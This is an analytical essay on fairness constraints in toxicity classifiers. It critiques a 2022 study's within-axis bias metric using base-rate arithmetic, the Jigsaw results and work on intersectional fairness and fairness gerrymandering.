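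A within-axis tolerance of 2τ admits every classifier that a uniform tolerance of τ admits, and some more, so the lowest ordinary loss attainable under it is at least as low. *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020) gives an example of how the loss depends on the strictness of the constraints. Before adjustment, the model's two error rates differed between two groups by 24 and 40 percentage points. Constraints looser than those differences did not increase the loss. The loss increased most, by 0.10, when both differences had to be zero.

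### What "suboptimal" could mean

If "suboptimal" means having a higher loss than necessary, Cheng and colleagues' claim is nearly a truism. Removing fairness constraints cannot raise the lowest attainable loss, regardless of what language about gender and religion is like, and the same is true of removing all of them. A developer who accepts the uniform standard has already decided that fairness is worth some loss.

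"Suboptimal" could also mean that more bias remains than necessary. Requiring exactly equal error rates across all groups would not cause this, because a classifier that matches the overall error rates for every group also has equal rates within each axis, so it scores zero on both the uniform metric and the joint metric (again assuming no overlap). If uniform training leaves more bias within the axes than within-axis training does, the cause must be the tolerances or how well the training works.

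The most interesting reading of the claim is about the difficulty of training, because that reading can be tested. Training a neural network is not guaranteed to find the best classifier that satisfies the constraints, and trying to match race with gender might make it worse at matching black with white. To test this, a researcher could train one classifier under each rule on the same data and score each with both metrics. The 2022 experiment did not make this comparison, because it did not train a classifier for several identities under uniform constraints.

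The within-axis rule could in theory make training either easier or harder, but it limits the damage from small groups. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) measured the gap between the best- and worst-treated groups for models evaluated on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants. The test set included only seven Asian defendants and one Native American. For one model, the gap was 100 points with these groups and 29.6 without them. Gencoglu's version of the uniform rule also acts on the extreme groups, so one badly estimated group can dominate the constraints for every axis, whereas under the within-axis rule it affects only the constraints for its own axis.

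Comparing groups only within the same identity also has drawbacks. Gencoglu's shortcut of limiting only the highest and lowest rates needs four conditions for each axis, or 12 for gender, race and religion, and extra conditions make it harder for training to converge. The reference rates are also noisier. A random batch of 128 Jigsaw comments contains about 15 toxic ones for estimating the overall FNR, but fewer than four of those are about race.

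### Base rates and the false positive rate

Cheng and colleagues also mention that the identities have unevenly distributed data, which they say makes the optimisation harder. Differences in base rates provide a more solid argument for within-axis comparison than swear words do, at least for some axes. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gave an equation that connects a group's base rate with its error rates:

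FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the group's base rate, and PPV (positive predictive value, or precision) is the share of flagged comments that are toxic. The equation follows from the definitions, so it holds for every classifier that flags at least one toxic comment. In the invented example from the start, 200 comments about Muslims are toxic and 800 are harmless, so p is 0.2.

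1. The classifier misses 25% of the toxic comments, so it correctly flags 200 × 0.75 = 150.
2. It also flags 120 harmless comments, so its precision is 150/270, or 56%. There are (1 − PPV)/PPV = 0.8 false alarms for each correct flag.
3. Dividing the 150 × 0.8 = 120 false alarms by the 800 harmless comments gives an FPR of 15%.

In the equation, p/(1 − p) is the ratio of toxic to harmless comments, here 200/800. If two groups have the same precision and FNR, the group with the higher ratio must have the higher FPR. With a precision of 60% and an FNR of 30%, a base rate of 30%, roughly that for race in the Jigsaw data, gives an FPR of 20%. A base rate of 14%, roughly that for gender, gives 7.6%. A classifier with the same precision and FNR on both axes would therefore wrongly flag harmless comments about race more than two and a half times as often as harmless comments about gender.

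The next table applies the same precision and FNR to the actual base rates of all seven groups. The FPRs are calculated rather than measured, and the axis rates do not account for overlap.

| Group | Base rate | Calculated FPR | Points from overall rate (6.0%) | Points from axis rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 15.0% | 8.2% | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| Female | 13.7% | 7.4% | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Black | 31.4% | 21.4% | 15.4 | 2.0 |
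| White | 28.1% | 18.2% | 12.2 | 1.1 |
| Christian | 9.1% | 4.7% | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Jewish | 16.2% | 9.0% | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Muslim | 22.8% | 13.8% | 7.8 | 6.2 |

The base rates for men and women differ by less than one point, so matching these groups with each other requires little adjustment. *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023) also reports similar base rates for the two genders, 15.05% and 13.66%, so that conclusion seems safe. The two racial groups differ by about 3 points, but each differs from both genders by at least 10. Comparing groups only within gender or within race therefore avoids most of the conflict between equal error rates and equal precision.

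Comparing groups only within the same identity makes little difference for religion, because the calculated FPR is 4.7% for Christians and 13.8% for Muslims, a gap of 9 points within a single axis. Changing from the overall rate to the axis rates cuts the contribution of race to FPED from 27.6 points to 3.1 and that of gender from 3.6 to 0.8, but that of religion only from 12.1 to 10.5, which is nearly three quarters of the remaining total. The axis rates for gender and religion are also almost the same, at 7.8% and 7.6%, so base rates give no reason to separate those two axes.

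The overall error rates that Surana measured show a similar pattern. Compared with comments that mention no identity, the error rate was 3.8 points higher for comments about Christians, 9.3 points higher for those about Muslims and 11.6 points higher for those about Jews. The largest gap within religion was 7.8 points, compared with 3.2 within race and 1.5 within gender. Only 83 of the test comments were about Jews, but the figures suggest that religious groups do not form a natural category for a classifier in the way that genders might.

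### What equal error rates cost

Equal error rates are still possible. Hardt and colleagues point out that a perfect classifier has them, as does one that gives every comment the same label. A developer can also equalise both error rates of an existing classifier by changing some of its decisions at random, with probabilities that depend on the group. Finding the probabilities that do this at the lowest loss is a linear program, which computers can solve routinely. Unlike a constraint in training, this method requires knowing each comment's group when the classifier is in use.

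Chouldechova's equation shows that a developer who equalizes error rates for Christians and Muslims must give up equal precision. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 7.6% of harmless comments and misses 30% of toxic ones for both groups. Its precision is then 48% on comments about Christians and 73% on comments about Muslims. A moderator would find that more than half of the flagged comments about Christians are harmless.

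If the developer requires 60% precision for both groups and lowers the FPR for Muslims to the Christian level of 4.7%, the FNR for Muslims has to rise. The classifier would flag fewer harmless comments about Muslims, but it would miss 76% of the toxic ones, compared with 30% of those about Christians.

The same trade-off exists between axes. To bring the FPR for a group with a 30% base rate down from 20% to 7.6%, the developer can raise precision from 60% to 80%, let the FNR rise from 30% to 73%, or make smaller changes to both. Cheng and colleagues avoid this trade-off between black people and women by not comparing them, but the within-axis rule still imposes it between religious groups.

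*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through an example in which two groups have base rates of 50% and 30%. With a common threshold of 0.50, precision is fairly similar, at 73.1% and 68.5%, but the FPRs are 26.7% and 9.3%. Lowering the threshold to 0.30 for the group with the lower base rate raises its FPR to 26.9% and cuts its FNR from 52.6% to 26.6%, so both error rates nearly match the other group's. According to the equation, precision for the group with the lower threshold falls to about 54%. The developer has achieved parity by wrongly flagging almost three times as many harmless cases in that group, while the other group gains nothing.

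Better classifiers reduce the conflict. With 90% precision and an FNR of 10%, the calculated FPR is 1.0% for Christians and 3.0% for Muslims, which would satisfy a 3-point tolerance under either rule. Allowing a tolerance also reduces the conflict. In the table above, the FPR for Muslims would only have to fall from 13.8% to about 9.4% to meet a 3-point within-axis tolerance. With the FNR unchanged, this requires a precision of 69% for Muslims and 60% for Christians, a much smaller difference than exact equality requires.

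Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, measured this room for compromise by counting the combinations of FPR, FNR and precision that two groups could have if each measure could differ between the groups by a few points. With a margin of 5 points, many combinations remained even when the base rates differed by up to 20 points. Fewer remained when both base rates were low. For example, base rates of 10% and 20% left fewer combinations than 40% and 50%. This is a drawback for toxicity detection, because toxic comments are a minority in every group.

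In tests on real data, they looked for selections of people that nearly equalised all three measures without lowering precision, which they capped at 70%. For a German test in Ukraine, with base rates of 9% in cities and 27% in the countryside, no selection of any size met these conditions. For a task about travel times in New York, the base rates of four racial groups differed by slightly more, but all were between 48% and 70%, and suitable selections existed for anything from 5% to 55% of the people. The base rates for Christians and Muslims, 9.1% and 22.8%, look more like those in the German test.

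Jiang and Dobriban approximately equalized error rates, precision and flagging rates across groups, all at once, on two standard datasets, one about defendants and one about incomes, with close to the smallest possible loss of accuracy. The result may not carry over to toxic comments, because the base rates in the defendant data were fairly high, at 51% for black and 39% for white defendants in Chouldechova's sample.

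If differing base rates are the real reason not to compare black people with women, a developer could write them into the constraint directly and leave the axes out of it. *Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact* (2023) proposes a rule of this kind. For a group S with a higher base rate than everyone else, written ~S, it requires

FPR(S) − FPR(~S) ≤ λ × (p(S) − p(~S)).

If the group's base rate is not higher, the rule does not allow its FPR to be higher either. The number λ sets how much extra FPR the rule allows for each point of extra base rate. With λ = 0 the rule allows no extra FPR, and with a very large λ it allows almost any amount for a slight difference in base rates. The developer derives λ from the relative harms of a missed case, a false alarm and a disparity between groups.

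Such a rule would apply the same test to the gap between Muslims and Christians as to the gap between race and gender, unlike the within-axis rule. With λ = 1, it would allow every difference in the table of calculated FPRs, because those differences come entirely from the base rates. The classifier in the earlier four-group example would still violate it if the base rates for race and gender were equal, but would satisfy the within-axis rule whatever the base rates were.

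## The Jigsaw experiment and what its numbers show

Cheng and colleagues trained eight versions of a toxicity classifier on the Jigsaw comments to test joint mitigation, which reduces bias on several axes in one training run. The baseline had no fairness constraints. Three models had constraints on one axis, three on a pair of axes, and one on gender, race and religion together. The three-axis model had about a quarter of the baseline's total bias, and Cheng and colleagues concluded that joint mitigation beats treating each identity separately. But they scored the baseline and single-axis models with one measure of bias and the other four models with another. They also trained no model under uniform constraints on all three axes, so they have no measurement to support their case against uniform constraints.

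### The eight models

Cheng and colleagues reused Gencoglu's published code, which feeds each comment through the language model sentence-DistilBERT and then a small three-layer network. They trained for 25 passes through the data instead of Gencoglu's 75, and again kept the version from each run with the highest validation F1. They ran every experiment five times and published the averages.

Each bias figure in the table is FPED plus FNED for one axis, in percentage points. AUC is the chance, in percent, that the classifier gives a randomly chosen toxic comment a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one.

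| Constrained axes | Reference rate | Gender bias | Race bias | Religion bias | Total bias | F1 | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | Overall | 10.36 | 65.98 | 41.16 | 117.50 | 51.21 | 85.07 | 87.78 |
| Gender | Overall | 5.53 | 47.79 | 26.54 | 79.86 | 54.93 | 89.83 | 87.73 |
| Race | Overall | 7.78 | 39.58 | 34.95 | 82.31 | 54.93 | 89.50 | 87.15 |
| Religion | Overall | 11.26 | 66.53 | 26.41 | 104.20 | 55.42 | 89.36 | 87.71 |
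| Gender, race | Axis | 6.98 | 8.28 | 22.13 | 37.40 | 55.30 | 89.06 | 87.38 |
| Gender, religion | Axis | 6.13 | 5.97 | 22.88 | 34.98 | 55.43 | 89.74 | 87.61 |
| Race, religion | Axis | 4.44 | 5.98 | 22.37 | 32.79 | 54.52 | 90.10 | 86.86 |
| All three | Axis | 5.65 | 4.72 | 20.29 | 30.65 | 54.74 | 90.01 | 87.62 |

The first four rows are comparable with one another. Constraints on gender cut total bias by 32%, those on race by 30% and those on religion by 11%. The model with gender constraints also had much less bias on race and religion than the baseline, so Cheng and colleagues inferred that the biases are positively correlated.

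The gender model repeats Gencoglu's experiment with the same comments, code and tolerances, but it reduced bias less. Gender bias fell by 47%, from 10.36 points to 5.53, whereas Gencoglu reduced it by 79% from a baseline of 14.7. The shorter training may explain part of this. But the two unconstrained baselines already differ by more than 4 points, which is more than most of the differences among the last four rows.

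Cheng and colleagues do not report how much results varied across their five runs. Baldini and colleagues fine-tuned more than a dozen language models on two toxicity datasets and found that fairness can vary even more than accuracy between runs that differ only in their random starting point. Small groups add sampling noise. The test set has fewer than 200 toxic comments about Jews, so if a model misses about half of them, the standard error of that group's FNR is nearly 4 points. Models scored on the same comments share some of that error, so the differences between them are less noisy than the scores themselves. Still, the 2.1-point gap between the three-axis model and the race-and-religion model is weak evidence that a third axis helps.

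### Two measures of bias in one table

Cheng and colleagues scored the baseline and single-axis models against the overall error rates, but the joint models against the axis rates. They call the first measure unsuitable "when multiple forms of bias are present", although they apply it to all three axes in the first four rows. As in the earlier example with four groups, switching measures can remove most of the measured bias even when the classifier has not changed.

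The results for race and gender fit that explanation. Race bias is at least 39 points in the first four rows, which use the overall reference, and at most 9 in the last four, which use the axis reference. Gender bias falls less, from a range of about 5.5 to 11 points to a range of 4 to 7. One would expect this if error rates for black people and white people were far from the overall rate but close to each other, while those for men and women were fairly close to the overall rate and to each other.

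Results from another classifier can be used to estimate the effect of the switch. *WILDS* gives error rates by group for DistilBERT models trained on the same collection of comments. The training balanced toxic and harmless comments but ignored identity. The models wrongly flagged 27.8% of harmless comments about black people and 26.6% of those about white people, compared with 11.6% for men and 10.0% for women. Average accuracy was 90.2%. If the models missed about a quarter of all toxic comments, as was typical for the individual groups, their overall false positive rate (FPR) was about 8%. The next table compares both measures for the *WILDS* models, calculated from these rates, with the 2022 results.

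| Axis | *WILDS*, overall reference | *WILDS*, axis reference | 2022 baseline, overall reference | 2022 three-axis model, axis reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 7 | 3 | 10.36 | 5.65 |
| Race | 47 | 2 | 65.98 | 4.72 |
| Religion | 28 | 17 | 41.16 | 20.29 |
| Total | 82 | 22 | 117.50 | 30.65 |

The two *WILDS* columns describe the same models, so the fall from 82 to 22 points, or 73%, comes entirely from the change of reference. That is nearly the same as the 74% fall from the 2022 baseline to the three-axis model. On the axis-based measure, models with no identity constraints have a lower total than the model Cheng and colleagues trained to minimise bias on all three axes.

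The comparison is rough. The *WILDS* models were stronger to begin with because their training adjusted the whole language model, not just a small network on top of it. Their third religious group combines Jews with Hindus, Buddhists, atheists and others. The calculation ignores comments that belong to two groups. It also starts from averages over five runs, in which gaps in opposite directions cancel out, so the score for a single run would be somewhat higher. A drop of the size that Cheng and colleagues report could occur even if the 2022 constraints had no effect, though this doesn't prove that they had none.

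Scoring all eight models on both measures would have settled the question without training any new models. It would also have shown how far the three-axis model's error rates for comments about race are from the overall rates, which can't be determined from its race bias of 4.72 points. Classifiers trained on these comments still perform poorly on race. *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) reports 44.0% accuracy on harmless comments about black people, the lowest of any group, and 60.1% on harmless comments about Muslims.

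### Bias on axes without constraints

The four joint models are evaluated with the same measure, so comparing them is a fairer test of the within-axis constraints. If the constraints work, bias along an axis should be lower in models trained with a constraint on that axis than in models trained without one.

| Axis | Pair model that leaves it out | Pair models that constrain it | Three-axis model |
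|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 4.44 | 6.13 and 6.98 | 5.65 |
| Race | 5.97 | 5.98 and 8.28 | 4.72 |
| Religion | 22.13 | 22.37 and 22.88 | 20.29 |

Among the pair models, bias on each axis was lower when the training constraints left that axis out. For example, the model trained with constraints on gender and religion had less race bias (5.97) than the model trained with constraints on gender and race (8.28). The only joint model with no constraint on gender had the lowest gender bias of all the models.

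The margins are mostly small, so they don't show that constraining an axis makes it worse. When the third axis was added to a pair, bias on that axis rose by 1.2 points for gender and fell by 1.3 for race and 1.8 for religion. Cheng and colleagues would attribute the low bias on unconstrained axes to positive correlation, with constraints on one identity also helping the others. Another possibility is that the error rates within gender and within race were already similar, as they were in the *WILDS* models, so there was little bias for the constraints to remove. The table gives no axis-based score for the baseline, which would be needed to distinguish these explanations.

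Religion accounts for 20.29 of the 30.65 points of bias that remain in the three-axis model, or 66%, which is about four times as much as either other axis. Religion has a third group and the widest spread of base rates, and the third group alone would not produce a difference that large. In the *WILDS* results, the false positive rate is 7.4% for Christians and 19.3% for Muslims, a wider gap than the one between Muslims and either racial group.

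The within-axis constraints did not hold for religion. The two tolerances allow 5 points of bias per group, or 15 for three groups. On the test comments, all four joint models exceeded the 15-point total by more than 5 points, so at least one religious group was outside its tolerance. The maximum for gender and race is 10 points each, and every joint model was below it.

The same arithmetic gives Cheng and colleagues some support that they did not claim. Their race-only model had to bring the error rates for black people and white people close to the overall rates, as a uniform rule requires for those groups. Success would have reduced race bias to at most 10 points, but it fell only from 65.98 to 39.58. The religion-only model also failed, with a bias of 26.41 points when success would have meant at most 15. Matching the error rates for comments about race to those for all other comments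 was evidently hard for this small network, even with no other axis to satisfy.

That result supports the claim that a uniform constraint is hard to meet, but not that it leads to a worse classifier. The race-only model still removed 40% of race bias, measured against the overall rates, and its F1 score was slightly higher than the three-axis model's. The within-axis constraints may also have left comments about race as far from the overall rate as they were in the baseline.

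### Accuracy and the number of flagged comments

Cheng and colleagues found that reducing bias did not make the classifier less useful. AUC barely changed, while F1 rose from 51.21 for the baseline to 54.74 for the three-axis model, and accuracy rose from 85.07% to 90.01%. The accuracy gain is less meaningful than it looks because only 11.4% of the comments are toxic, so a classifier that flagged nothing would be 88.6% accurate, which is higher than the baseline.

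AUC depends only on how a classifier ranks comments, whereas F1 and accuracy also depend on the threshold. When AUC stays the same and the other two rise, the most likely explanation is that the classifier now flags fewer comments, without having become better at telling toxic ones from harmless ones. Accuracy, F1 and the base rate together determine the error rates, but the results below are approximate because the published scores are averages.

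| Constrained axes | Comments flagged | FPR | FNR | Total bias | Reference rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 19% | 13% | 31% | 117.50 | Overall |
| Religion | 12% | 7% | 42% | 104.20 | Overall |
| Race | 12% | 6% | 44% | 82.31 | Overall |
| Gender | 11% | 6% | 46% | 79.86 | Overall |
| Gender, race | 13% | 7% | 41% | 37.40 | Axis |
| Gender, religion | 12% | 6% | 44% | 34.98 | Axis |
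| Race, religion | 10% | 5% | 48% | 32.79 | Axis |
| All three | 11% | 5% | 47% | 30.65 | Axis |

The baseline flagged nearly 20% of comments, and the constrained models flagged between 10% and 13%. Every constrained model had about half the baseline's FPR or less, but missed more of the toxic comments. The three-axis model missed nearly half of them, compared with under a third for the baseline. That is a substantial loss for people who are targets of abuse, and it isn't visible in the F1 scores.

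Total bias tends to fall as the models flag fewer comments, the same trade that made Gencoglu's Jigsaw result hard to interpret. Among the four models scored against the overall rates, the ranking by total bias exactly matches the ranking by comments flagged. The rankings also match among the joint models, except that the three-axis model flagged slightly more comments than the race-and-religion model and still had less bias. Eight averages cannot establish that flagging less caused the improvement, but this study, like Gencoglu's, lacks a baseline with a higher threshold, which could rule that out and would take almost no effort to run. Baldini and colleagues included a test of this kind in their study of toxicity classifiers, changing only the threshold to measure its effect.

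During parts of the three-axis model's training, total bias rose and fell with F1. Cheng and colleagues concluded that fairness and performance are inherently at odds. If they are right, their method of choosing the pass with the highest F1 as the final model works against fairness, because that pass is likely to be one of the more biased ones.

### Comments about black men and white men

The constraints cover men, women, black people and white people separately, but not combinations of them. Cheng and colleagues examined two combinations in the three-axis model, black men and white men. Both had a higher FPR and a lower FNR than men, black people or white people as a whole, so the classifier was more likely to flag a comment in either combination, whether or not it was toxic.

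They interpreted this as a larger bias against intersectional identities, meaning combinations of groups from different axes. Comments about black men and white men are also labeled toxic more often than comments about the single groups. The difference looked wider in the model's error rates than in the labels, so they suggested that the model amplifies an imbalance already in the data. However, the two quantities are not directly comparable, since one measures how often comments are toxic and the other how often the model is wrong. A classifier that applies one threshold to all comments will usually have a higher FPR and a lower FNR where toxic comments are more common, even if it doesn't amplify the imbalance.

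The finding shows that a model can have low bias on the joint metric and still treat some combinations of identities worse. Cheng and colleagues published these rates only for the three-axis model and not for the baseline, so whether the constraints widened the gap is unknown. They also did not report results for black women or white women, although the data has labels for both gender and race.

"Black men" is also a loose description of the comments in this group, which annotators marked as mentioning both men and black people. A comment that complains about men in one sentence and black voters in the next would count. Some of the extra false alarms may come from comments that discuss several groups at once rather than from a bias against black men in particular.

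### Limits of the study and later research

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they tested few datasets and tasks, and that the data may contain other biases from comment selection or the annotators' backgrounds. They ask for tests on other language models and for more principled methods and measures of joint mitigation. Their limitations do not mention the change of measure or the missing uniform model. They attribute the three-axis model's success to comparing groups only within the same identity, which they say captures the "unique bias characteristics" of each identity. The experiment cannot support that explanation, because the joint models differ from the single-axis ones in both the number of axes and the reference rate.

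Cheng and colleagues posted the study in May 2022 and have not revised the posted version. There appears to be no published replication, and no later paper or public code that trains one classifier under uniform constraints and another under within-axis constraints on the same comments. Two follow-ups from 2022 studied other questions. *Bias Mitigation for Toxicity Detection via Sequential Decisions* (Cheng, Mosallanezhad and colleagues, 2022) treated reducing several biases as a series of decisions and again reported, on two datasets, that biases tend to be correlated. *Debiasing Word Embeddings with Nonlinear Geometry* (2022) studied joint mitigation in word embeddings (numerical representations of words) rather than in toxicity detection.

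The closest thing to the missing half of the experiment is a slightly older study, *Evaluating Debiasing Techniques for Intersectional Biases* (2021). Subramanian, Han and colleagues trained a hate-speech classifier on about 23,000 English tweets with each author's gender, age, location and race. One of their models held the recall (1 − FNR) of all eight groups on these four axes to the overall recall, which is a uniform constraint on one of the two error rates.

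Without constraints, a group's recall differed from overall recall by 10.2 points on average, across single groups and combinations of groups. The uniform constraint reduced this to 4.8 points, while F1 fell from 0.806 to 0.777. The largest difference fell from 33.8 points to 23.0. In a second experiment, which classified short biographies as nurses' or surgeons', a uniform constraint across gender and economic status cut the average difference from 10.0 points to 4.1 with almost no loss of F1 (0.955 to 0.953).

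Uniform constraints on several axes can therefore reduce bias considerably with a modest loss in performance. Subramanian and colleagues did not try a within-axis version, so their results cannot show whether it would have done better. They also grouped tweets by who wrote them, not by who was mentioned in them, and they left the FPR unconstrained, although most of the problem with comments about race is in the FPR.

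Researchers still use overall error rates as the reference outside toxicity detection. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) adds up FPED and FNED across subject domains, measuring both against the global error rates. Its tables leave out scores published in other studies and compare only methods rerun for the paper with the same data splits and measures. Under that rule, the baseline and the three-axis model of 2022 would have needed a common score to appear in the same table.

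## The case for protecting combinations of identities

A comment about black women counts toward the error rate for women and the error rate for black people. Neither the uniform nor the within-axis constraint limits the error rate for comments about black women specifically, so a classifier can satisfy either one and still misclassify those comments far more often than others. An intersectional constraint also covers combinations of groups from different axes. The 2022 experiment found a higher false positive rate (FPR) for comments about black men, which suggests that such a constraint may be needed.

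In *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning*, Gohar and Cheng (2023) distinguish "independent" fairness definitions, which consider one attribute at a time, from "intersectional" ones, which consider combinations such as black women. The uniform and within-axis constraints are both independent in this sense, because they compare the same seven groups and differ only in the reference rate. Gohar and Cheng warn that reducing bias on separate attributes can leave bias against their combinations in place.

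### Fairness gerrymandering

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a population that is half black and half white, with equal numbers of men and women in each race. A classifier that selects every black man and every white woman, and nobody else, selects half of each race and half of each gender, but no black women or white men.

| Share selected | Men | Women | Both sexes |
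|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The classifier selects half of the men, half of the women, half of the black people and half of the white people, so checking gender and race separately shows no inequality. But across the four combinations of gender and race, it treats people as unequally as possible, selecting everyone in two combinations and no one in the other two.

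The example also applies to error rates. Suppose each comment is about one person from this population, the classifier flags the comments about people who were selected, and toxic comments are equally common in all four combinations. The FPR and the false negative rate (FNR) are then 50% overall and for each group on either axis, so FPED, FNED and the joint bias metric are all zero. The classifier satisfies both the uniform and the within-axis constraint with no tolerance at all, even though it flags every harmless comment about a black man and misses every toxic comment about a black woman.

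A classifier can look fair on each group it was checked on but be badly unfair to a group that cuts across them. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favor one party. They found similar violations when they applied standard machine-learning methods to real datasets, and the problem can arise without anyone intending it.

Checking every conceivable group is not an option either, because any classifier that makes mistakes has an error rate of 100% on the cases it got wrong, and someone could always accuse it of being unfair to that group. Kearns and colleagues therefore require fairness only for groups that a simple rule can define from protected attributes. They mention Facebook's hate-speech policy of the time as a precedent in moderation. The policy protected combinations of protected attributes, so black women were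 a protected class separate from women and black people.

### What fairness on each axis guarantees

Error rates for single groups do put some limit on the error rates for combinations. Wrongly flagged comments about black women are a subset of the wrongly flagged comments about black people. If w is the share of harmless comments about black people that also mention women, then

FPR(black women) ≤ FPR(black people) / w.

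If the FPR for comments about black people is 10% and w is 25%, the FPR for comments about black women can be as high as 40%, which happens when all the false positives are comments about black women. If w is 10% or less, the limit is 100%, so the guarantee gives no protection. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the smallest combinations.

Molina and Loiseau (2022), in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, asked when the single axes reveal more than this. They measure disparities as ratios and take the logarithm, so that a ratio of 0.8 and its inverse, 1.25, count as equally large. For an axis k, the marginal unfairness is

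u_k = the largest |log( Pr(outcome | a_k) / Pr(outcome | a_k′) )|,

where a_k and a_k′ are any two groups on that axis. The intersectional unfairness u* has the same form, but compares full combinations such as black women and white men. Both definitions take the largest value over all outcomes as well. The measure builds on differential fairness, which Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018) proposed in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* and which requires the ratio for every pair of combinations to lie between e^−ε and e^ε.

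Their Proposition 3.1 assumes that the attributes are independent in the population, so that knowing someone's race does not help predict their gender, and that they are also independent among people who receive the same prediction. Under these assumptions, u* is at most the sum of the u_k. If only one outcome matters, such as publication, u* equals that sum.

The proof is short. By Bayes' theorem,

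Pr(publish | black, woman) = Pr(publish) × Pr(black, woman | publish) / Pr(black, woman).

The two conditions allow each joint probability on the right to be split into a factor for race and a factor for gender, which gives

Pr(publish | black, woman) = Pr(publish | black) × Pr(publish | woman) / Pr(publish).

The ratio between two combinations is then the product of the ratios on each axis, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum.

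Suppose a very strict filter publishes 45% of all comments. It publishes 50% of those about men and 40% of those about women, and also 50% of those about white people and 40% of those about black people. The ratio on each axis is 0.8. According to Gohar and Cheng, US anti-discrimination guidelines treat an outcome as biased when this ratio is below 0.8, so the filter just passes on both axes. If all four combinations are equally common and the conditions hold for publication, the filter publishes 55.6% of the comments about white men (0.5 × 0.5 / 0.45) and 35.6% of those about black women (0.4 × 0.4 / 0.45). The ratio between these two rates is 0.64, which is below the threshold. A third axis with a ratio of 0.8 would lower it to 0.51.

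The same result applies to error rates if they are calculated on only harmless comments or only toxic ones. If false positive rates differed by a factor of 1.5 along each of two axes, they would differ by a factor of 2.25 between the best- and worst-treated combinations.

The classifier of Kearns and colleagues meets the first condition, because race and sex are independent in the population, but it breaks the second. Among the people it selects, every Black person is a man and every white person is a woman, so race determines sex. The unfairness summed over the axes is zero, but the true intersectional unfairness is infinite because two of the combinations have a selection rate of zero. Molina and Loiseau give a milder version, in which the classifier selects 75% of two combinations and 25% of the other two. Each single group still has a selection rate of 50%, but people in the first two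 combinations are three times as likely to be selected as people in the other two.

Molina and Loiseau concede that their conditions are almost never met by chance. The conditions are especially strict for a classifier with only two outcomes, because if two axes are independent in the population and within each outcome, at most one of them can have any disparity. In the filter example above, the axes are independent among published comments but not among rejected ones, which is enough only because the example concerns publication alone. Identities are not independent in the Jigsaw comments either, since comments about men mention women far more often than comments in general do.

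For dependent attributes, Molina and Loiseau prove a weaker guarantee that allows exceptions. It concerns the disparity between the combinations of two people drawn at random from those who received a randomly chosen outcome. In all but a chosen fraction of such draws, this disparity is no larger than the sum over the axes plus a penalty. The penalty is zero when both independence conditions hold, and it grows with the distance from them and as the developer allows fewer exceptions. With exceptions in 10% of draws, the penalty is about nine times Molina and Loiseau's measure of that distance. At a distance of only 0.1, the ratio between two combinations could therefore be about 2.4 times as large as the sum over the axes alone would allow.

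They admit that the bounds are loose. In one experiment, they trained a model to predict poverty from 1990 US census data and compared combinations of eight attributes, including sex and Hispanic origin. The plain sum of the single-axis disparities was a better estimate than the bounds, and on average it came reasonably close to the true intersectional unfairness. Single-axis measurements can therefore be informative about combinations, provided that the developer adds up the disparities. Looking only at the worst axis would miss how they accumulate.

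### Which standard implies which

In *Fairness with Overlapping Groups*, Yang, Cisse and Koyejo (2020) distinguish three sets of groups that a constraint might cover. They call the largest set "gerrymandering", even though covering it is what protects against gerrymandering.

| Groups covered | Number for M axes with two groups each | Number for two genders, two races and three religions |
|---|---|---|
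| Each group on each axis ("independent") | 2M | 7 |
| Full combinations of all axes ("intersectional") | 2^M | 12 |
| Single groups and combinations of any size ("gerrymandering") | 3^M | 36 |

The last row includes the whole population as one of its groups. It also includes Black women as a group, while the second row divides them further by religion.

Yang and colleagues prove that fairness for the full combinations implies fairness for all the coarser groups. For error rates, this is because the rate for a coarser group is an average of the rates for its combinations. The FPR for women, for example, is a weighted average of the FPRs for the combinations that make up women, so it lies between the lowest and highest of them. If every full combination is within 3 percentage points of the reference rate, every coarser group is too. The reverse does not hold, as the table of black men and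 white women shows. *Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems* (2019) makes this one-way implication a key requirement for any measure of intersectional fairness, and *Intersectional Fairness* (2023) uses it to argue for ensuring fairness at the most detailed level.

The implication holds only if the combinations cover everyone in the group, which is easier to achieve with people than with comments. A comment about women may mention no race. In the Jigsaw data, 13.2% of comments mention women, while at most 9.9% mention black or white people, so at least a quarter of the comments about women mention neither race. Equal error rates for black women and white women would not constrain the error rate on those comments. To restore the guarantee, a developer has to treat "no race mentioned" as a further category. Since a comment can also mention several groups on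 the same axis, dividing the comments completely by the seven groups gives up to 2^7 = 128 cells.

The within-axis rule also does not clearly extend to combinations, because black women belong to two axes with different reference rates. One option is to treat race and gender as a single axis and hold comments about black women to the rate for all comments that mention both a race and a gender. This would still compare like with like, but the rate for comments about black women would then have to match the rate for comments about white men.

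### The limits of the data

Yang and colleagues accept that many consider intersectional fairness the ideal, but they defend the weaker standard of fairness on each attribute because it is much easier to enforce and still covers a broad range of people, whereas combinations of minority groups are often missing from a sample. For example, if mentions of different identities were independent, the Jigsaw test set of about 60,600 comments would contain roughly 300 comments about black women but only about six about black Jewish women. The true numbers may be higher, since comments about one identity often mention others, but no realistic overlap would provide enough comments about black Jewish women for a reliable error rate.

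This is a good argument against requiring every combination to meet the same tolerance, but a weaker one for ignoring combinations, because some are large enough to check. Molina and Loiseau propose merging attributes wherever the data allows, so a developer could measure race and gender jointly and religion separately.

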